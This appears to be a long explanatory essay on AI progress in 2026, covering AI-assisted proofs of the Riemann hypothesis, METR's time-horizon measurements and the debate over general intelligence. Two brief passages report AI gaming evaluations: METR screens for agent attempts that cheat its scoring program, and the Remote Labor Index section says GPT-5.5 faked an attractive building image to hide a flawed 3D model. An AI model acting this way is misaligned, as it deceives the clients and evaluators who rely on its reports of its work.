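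On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unnamed internal model. One proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, and a second reached 11/12 by another method. Mathematicians call the existence of such a fixed boundary below 1 the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person would have won an instant Fields Medal for proving it. By symmetry, the nontrivial zeros must then have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis puts them all on the line at 1/2, and kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* points out that the strip still leaves infinitely many places for zeros off that line.

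The release is a large real example of proposing and checking. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 groups of results, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the results came from a single prompt and an average of three hours' computing, though quasi-Riemann was an exception. A success rate near 10% is a hundred times the one in the invented example, so a checker has far fewer wrong answers to sift out.

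Qubit's *A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered the main results of only 162 of the 722 papers. OpenAI warned that some of the other 560 might be wrong, and soon withdrew three of them. That is a low error rate, but it could well rise, because people need much longer to read a paper than the model took to write it.

### The proof of 20 November

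On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis. He also posted the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions. The generalized version limits, for example, how unevenly the primes divide between those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

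The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He bounded the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so there can be at most D solutions. He lowered this limit by making each solution a multiple zero, as 3 is a double zero of (x − 3)². If every solution counts m times, there can be at most D ÷ m solutions. With D = 1,000 and m = 10, the limit falls from 1,000 to 100.

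Stepanov used derivatives to make a zero multiple, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge's substitute was a long chain of mathematical transformations, each imitating one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians and wrote that there were tens like it.

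Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the proof's central tension as between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576. If an object must be both highly divisible and small, few possibilities remain, and in this proof that limit eventually leads to Riemann's 1/2.

Verification took a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified four things:

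1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
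4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Breitner's checker and several independent ones written in different programming languages.

A proof this long needs a nearly perfect checker. A careful reader who missed one error per million lines could leave 17 errors in a faulty proof of 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own tests at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

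On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a rival 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Masullo had described the draft as far from ready.

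### Who did which part

The main evidence is Alpöge's own account. He chose the direction and combined two ideas, one of which was itself new, in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to a setting where the same trick might apply to whole numbers. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He isn't yet an expert in the areas of mathematics that Claude brought in, and he warned that his description of those parts, based on a machine-written summary, might make no sense. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had listed on the stock market the day before. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment, so nobody outside the company has been able to compare his account with a record of the conversations.

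An earlier attempt is the closest thing to a test of what Claude could do without Alpöge. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but produced a smaller new result about the zeta function. Three months later, with Alpöge's direction, it succeeded. The comparison isn't clean, because the later model may have been stronger and OpenAI's October papers had appeared in between. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline begins with one of those papers, which gave a construction related to Stepanov's. A rival company's language model therefore supplied one of the starting points.

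Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. The generalized hypothesis was much harder than anything in OpenAI's release, so work on it may have required expert guidance for that reason alone. It is still unclear whether that work required Alpöge's particular ideas or only someone who could recognise a promising direction.

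Lean confirmed the proof, but it is unclear whether Lean also helped find it, because the public accounts don't describe how Alpöge and Claude used it during the search. In similar cases, the discovery came before the formalization. Claude and a member of Anthropic's staff formalized the August result while two mathematicians were already examining it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, OpenAI's model completed a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, on 18 October, and the Lean version followed the next day.

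The size of the Riemann code, however, suggests that some of it was probably written while the search for a proof was still going on. Alpöge's timeline reaches the generalized hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he released the code. Writing all 17 million lines in those four days would have meant about 50 lines every second, though many copies of Claude working in parallel might manage that. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only 6.6% of the code belongs to the final argument and that the rest builds tools, many of them established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. If Claude formalized pieces as it went, Lean could have exposed false steps before anyone built on them.

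After the announcement, a language model and a checker clearly did work together. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, a compact one with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave directions and advice. An outside project had tried deleting unused code automatically and could remove only about 8%, so the shorter versions required rewriting, including some new arguments. This rewriting was safe because anyone could use Lean to check that a shorter proof still proved the same theorems. The compact version passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

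The result is extremely strong evidence for the component claim, because a language model that was useless as a component could not have done this work. Whether Lean took part in the search hardly affects this. Claude couldn't have memorized a proof that nobody had written, and practice on old problems would very rarely produce one. Forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain open until about 2035, and Tao had suggested 2050 only weeks earlier. How much the result supports the whole-system claim depends on Lean's role. Claude and one mathematician found the proof by themselves if Lean only confirmed it at the end, but if Lean corrected Claude at every stage, part of the credit belongs to a completely different kind of program.

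The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president told BBC News that the rules predate AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

### Where there is no checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include much of AI research. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because it is hard to test definitively whether a wedding plan is good.

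Even mathematics has parts that no checker covers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now know the proof is correct without knowing what it is. They want to know why the hypothesis is true, and Lean doesn't check that. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much recombines existing techniques. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, which he wrote with three AI models, was 265 pages long by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

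A checked proof can also come with a written explanation that doesn't match it. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it, but that check is no reason to trust the written argument.

Outside mathematics, many checks are exact enough but slow or expensive. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can run thousands of programs in a day, but a hospital can't try 5,000 treatments on one patient. A three-year trial also gives a language model very few chances to learn from its results. Simulations are faster, but the simulated users in Bean's medical trial did better with the models than real people did, so a system that learned from them could have become good at helping simulated users without becoming as good at helping real people.

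In law, policy or fiction, the checker is usually a person's judgement, or a model that imitates it. It will accept far more than one wrong answer in 10,000, and developers who train a model against it teach the model to produce answers that pass, whether or not they are right. Trying thousands of poor ideas then does more harm than good, because most of the ideas that pass will be wrong.

Progress in those fields is still possible, but the weaker the checker, the more the language model has to get right by itself. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 0.1% of the time, 9% of the accepted answers are right. That rises to 99% if the model is right half the time. The 2025 Olympiad models could already write mostly correct proofs without a checker, and the models that found problems in Masullo's draft were acting as imperfect checkers.

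## How long a task AI agents can finish

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* pointed out that by March 2025 AI systems outperformed experts on most exam-style problems, but it was unclear what that meant for real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring AI agents by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can finish. The best agents have since gone from tasks of about an hour to tasks of up to 27 hours, at least where a program can score the result. They do much worse when clients, colleagues or software maintainers judge the work.

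### Timing people, then testing models

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation finds it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.
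2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
3. It runs a model in a loop with tools and gives it six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring program.
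4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the task's length, H is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half for any value of b. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes two points on METR's curve for GPT-5, 50% success at 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes, which imply that b is about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would finish about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

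The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which are typically several times faster on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks, even with a perfect checker to pick out the successes.

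METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From one hour to 27

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
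|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and those for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By the time of Opus 4.6, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

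Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found the 27-hour figure in the table and a doubling of horizons about every 3.6 months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had estimated a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

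The difference between the two rates grows quickly:

horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it will grow from 27 hours to about 270 in a year, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks of one person's work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 90 hours, or a little over two weeks of work. Russell doubted in 2023 that language models could manage activity over long periods, and a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours would be a fair test of that doubt. Agents would reach that length in a little under two years at the faster pace and in about three and a half at the slower one.

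The same formula can be checked against past measurements. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted about 47. The measured figure was 27 hours, which implies an average doubling time of about 4.2 months, although METR changed its tasks during that period.

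*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing as fast once it is large. The pace had not slowed by November. A fitted curve can't predict when it will, because it describes past results but not their causes.

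### What else moves the curve

METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can finish depend heavily on which tasks it uses. When it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

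The human times are also approximate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that collection that were eight hours or longer, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include this uncertainty. An error as large as the differences between individual testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the November figure of 27 hours would become 12 or 62. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that doubles every task's estimated length also doubles every horizon. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the horizons themselves, unless the errors are larger for long tasks than for short ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

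Equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was made in this easier range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, so this finding gives no reason to discount the progress since.

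*How to game the METR plot* makes a more sweeping objection, that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from fitting this kind of curve. If there are few long tasks, solving one more of them noticeably lengthens a model's horizon, and developers are trying to improve at this kind of work. That is a good reason to distrust any one model's exact position on the plot. But the choice of curve doesn't affect whether a model can finish an eight-hour task that its predecessors couldn't, and nearly all the long tasks that METR chose in 2025 had been solved a year later.

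Critics also dislike the 50% threshold. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar and says the central problem with these systems is reliability. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, only about 4 hours at 80%. METR replies that the trends at the two thresholds are very similar. If so, requiring 80% success mostly delays each milestone, by about seven months at the current pace, because a fourfold gap is two doublings. Nobody has good data at 99% success, which is closer to what an employer would want from someone working unsupervised.

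### Work without an automatic score

The hardest objection to answer is that METR's original tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program had to be able to score every task, so few were open-ended. None involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few penalized a single mistake. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called the narrow choice of domain an important limitation. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

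Much of the unevenness is probably because developers can train models directly on work that a program can score. Some of METR's November tests needed judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

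### Research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Since September 2026 OpenAI has published estimates of how its agents do on tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November, gives these rates of unaided success:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that staff may have given the agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work, and overstate it if researchers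 learned which jobs suit an agent.

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

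These agents succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting two to four hours, roughly a ninth of the 27 hours that METR measured. Much of the gap may come from how the two organisations count time. METR's testers are new to the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project could be several times faster, perhaps as much as ten times, which could account for all of the gap at the 50% level.

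It can't account for Naam's comparison at 80% success. He estimates that agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. Benchmark scores would have predicted horizons 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because he derived the predictions from a general index of ability rather than measuring them. But the gap may be there because real work contains many short tasks with an unexpected obstacle, while METR's testing removes most such obstacles in advance. Length would then be a poorer guide to difficulty in real work, and even quick jobs would fail fairly often.

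OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents useful anyway. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at customer prices. Staff surveyed said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents for three months. Yet the specialists who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with most of the key ideas behind the models. One said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

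METR spent 11 weeks investigating the same question at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though people remained in control of the research. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, but other kinds of spending may have.

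Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That doesn't seem to match a lab whose progress has doubled. The staff may be overestimating, and many had used the newest model for only a small part of the year. Research also includes waiting for experiments, and writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait much.

A July 2026 experiment by METR tested how well AI agents do AI research alone. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. By early 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models an already highly tuned version to improve and let each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the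 apparent gains of two older models were noise. Each 1% gain made by people had taken roughly $2,500 worth of labour.

METR uses these costs to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper researcher only below this budget. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original. Such small refinements are useful to a lab, but making them is far from inventing the next training method.

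### When clients and maintainers judge

Code that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use. Maintainers of a shared software project usually decide whether to accept a change, but SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real software repairs, runs the project's automatic tests instead. Maintainers rejected half of the passing changes because of poor code quality or broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result and not just the test score.

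If maintainers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, an agent would need to pass the tests on every task to have half its work accepted, so its 50% time horizon would shrink to the shortest tasks. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because reviewers also send back code by human programmers, and an agent that received the same comments could often fix the problem. Still, if an agent's horizon for passing tests is 27 hours, its horizon for work that a maintainer would accept on first review could be far shorter.

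The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work from other professions, judged by a client's standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is good enough for a paying client to accept.

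When the index started in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5 was tested on only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Stronger models have come out since then.

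A sixfold rise in about eight months is very fast, but agents that fail five paid projects in six are still very far from replacing freelancers. Many of the projects require an agent to operate graphical software and judge how the result looks, which METR's programming tasks rarely require. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that projects that took people longer were not generally harder for the agents, so a time horizon, which assumes that success falls as tasks get longer, would mean little here.

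Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. When one of its researchers first tried this in February 2026, AI failed all of his tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a list of what good work should contain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a colleague several hours, but someone still has to find what is missing and add it.

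### Why a long task is better evidence than an exam

Exam questions are mostly independent, so a wrong answer usually loses only the marks for that question. In a long task, an early mistake can ruin everything built on it unless the agent notices. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a one-hour horizon, that risk is 50% an hour. With a 27-hour horizon, it is about 2.5%, because 0.975 multiplied by itself 27 times is about one half. Agents do make mistakes, so to reach that level they must catch and repair most of them, a skill the bar exam did not test.

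Recall is also a much worse explanation for success on these tasks. A model might have read the answer to a legal question, but it's unlikely to have read the exact sequence of errors it will meet while fixing an unfamiliar program. Success is therefore stronger evidence of general ability than an exam pass is. Intensive practice is still a strong rival explanation, because a model trained on huge numbers of software problems could have a long horizon on METR's tasks with little general ability.

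Success at freelance projects is harder to explain that way, because the projects cover 23 fields and no program can reliably score the results. One accepted floor plan is therefore better evidence of breadth than another solved programming task. As in Bean's medical trial, the failures are evidence against calling the models general-purpose AI, but they hardly weaken the claim that the models could be parts of a superintelligent system.

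None of these tests measures how well an agent learns a job. An employee who spent 27 hours on a first project would usually finish the tenth faster, and Russell's definition of general-purpose AI depends on that kind of learning. METR starts each attempt from scratch, so a model could have a very long time horizon without improving with practice.

### The model, its tools and its fellow agents

An agent's language model decides what to do next, writes the code and interprets the results. Ordinary software runs the commands, saves the files and returns any error messages. Without that software, the model couldn't run a test or detect that the test had failed, so every time horizon measures the model and the software together. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from additions like this rather than from larger models.

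METR ran the same models in two different sets of surrounding software, Vivaria and Inspect, which gives some evidence of how much an agent's ability depends on that software. On the enlarged set of tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other, and GPT-4o had horizons of 6 and 5 minutes. The choice of software made almost no difference, but o3's horizon was roughly twenty times GPT-4o's in both. Most of the difference in ability between those agents therefore came from the model, including the training that had taught it to reason and use tools. But both sets of software supplied the basic tools, so the comparison can't show how a model would do without them, or how much better-designed software might add today.

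Notes can matter more, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model must be able to interpret its notes to benefit from them, but if it loses them, it has to work everything out again. An agent couldn't finish a task of several weeks if everything it needed had to fit into one context window, so notes should contribute more as tasks get longer.

Multiple agents can divide up work or check each other's. By mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. This gets more done in a day, but dividing a job into independent pieces doesn't lengthen the time horizon as METR defines it, though having agents check the work might. In the July tests for the Remote Labor Index, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the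 budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this turned larger budgets into better work. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for the others, partly because it costs more to run, so its lead may not be due to the model alone.

The second agent has much the same weaknesses as the first. When the center tried AI judges instead of people, they ranked the AI models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry, which is the kind of work that agents are worst at.

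## The 2026 argument that general intelligence is already here

Exams, conversation, competition mathematics and long agent tasks each leave room for doubt about whether a model has general ability. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics answered yes and argued that the doubt disappears when people look at all the evidence together (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen led the group, which also included Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist; and David Danks, who works on philosophy and AI policy.

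Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the same claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. But the *Nature* commentary set out its standard of evidence unusually clearly and drew at least two critical replies in the same journal.

### What they count as general intelligence

The commentary starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Chen and colleagues don't stipulate anything more exact. In a passage quoted by Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, they say they prefer to work from cases, real and imaginary, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". People are the clearest example of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it is superhuman at arithmetic. They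 see no sharp line in between, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

In an article for the University of California, Johnson explains that they look for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own fields, or universal, since nobody can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability, though Chen complains that people often confuse it with superintelligence.

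This definition sets the bar at about the level of an individual person and leaves out speed of learning. Russell's general-purpose AI must learn new tasks quickly, so the commentary could be right by its own definition and still leave his question open. The blog reply *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to the more loaded term "AGI".

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is about the level of the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at Olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two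 tiers.

### From behaviour to intelligence

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head first. No single conversation or piece of work settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates.
3. It is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person, unless some relevant difference between them justifies it.
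4. Language models now provide the same kinds of evidence, often at a higher level than most people do.
5. General intelligence explains this record better than any rival explanation.
6. So language models have general intelligence.

Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. A detective who finds muddy boots, a broken window and an empty safe reasons the same way. Anyone who reasons this way can be wrong by overlooking another explanation that fits all the evidence.

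### Parrots, bodies, oracles and chess masters

The commentary answers ten objections. The best known is that language models are stochastic parrots and so must fail on truly new problems. That prediction already looked wrong, because two companies' models had reached the gold-medal standard on the new problems of the 2025 Olympiad. A critic can still make the weaker claim that models recombine familiar *techniques*, which is harder to refute because a new problem may need only old methods.

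Other critics say that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. These examples show that a mind can display intelligence without moving, but they are weaker evidence about how a mind becomes intelligent, since Hawking grew up with a working body.

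Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the serious version of the objection is that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. That objection is stronger against a chatbot than against an agent, which runs a program, reads the error message and tries again. Daniel Story also noticed that some of the tasks people do with their minds involve controlling a body, so the alien on the radio might fail the commentary's own starting definition.

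Models also seldom start anything unprompted. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would surely be intelligent in some sense. Conner objects that *general* intelligence may require forming new goals as circumstances change. Agents now do some of this, because debugging a complicated program for many hours requires setting and revising smaller goals. Like many employees, they still work on jobs that someone else chooses.

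Their weakest answer is to the objection that language models learn inefficiently, since a model needs a vast amount of text while a child learns a concept from a few examples. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence, as Russell and Chollet understand it, is largely the ability to learn the next thing. If both masters had to take up bridge next week, the one who learned chess faster would probably learn bridge faster too.

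### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus expand a short reply they published in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, Capraro studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca, and Marcus is a prominent critic of language models.

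The critics' main claim is that success on benchmarks does not imply general intelligence. A benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, developers can train for it, and models that do well on it may do much worse when conditions change slightly. The critics add that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that people who say it has arrived have weakened that definition.

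They are clearly right that no finite list of scores can guarantee success at something untested. But a person's record doesn't guarantee it either, and the commentary's argument only requires that general intelligence be the best explanation for the scores.

Their argument about hidden processes is stronger. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons that had learned to pick out photographs containing people also did so with photographs they had never seen. That doesn't show that pigeons can reason abstractly. The experiment is a good reason not to trust any one test, but it counts less against a broad record that includes translating letters and repairing programs, because the pigeons showed only one skill.

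They also describe a study in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and they answered confidently when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. This is a real weakness, but the researchers found it by examining more behaviour, specifically the confidence and reasons behind each verdict. The finding therefore supports testing models more thoroughly while still treating their behaviour as evidence.

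Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast, and it depends on how firms adopt AI as well as on what models can do. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks soon became outdated, as METR's best time horizon had reached 27 hours by November. Their complaint about unreliability still held in November, when none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

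### Knowing how the machine was made

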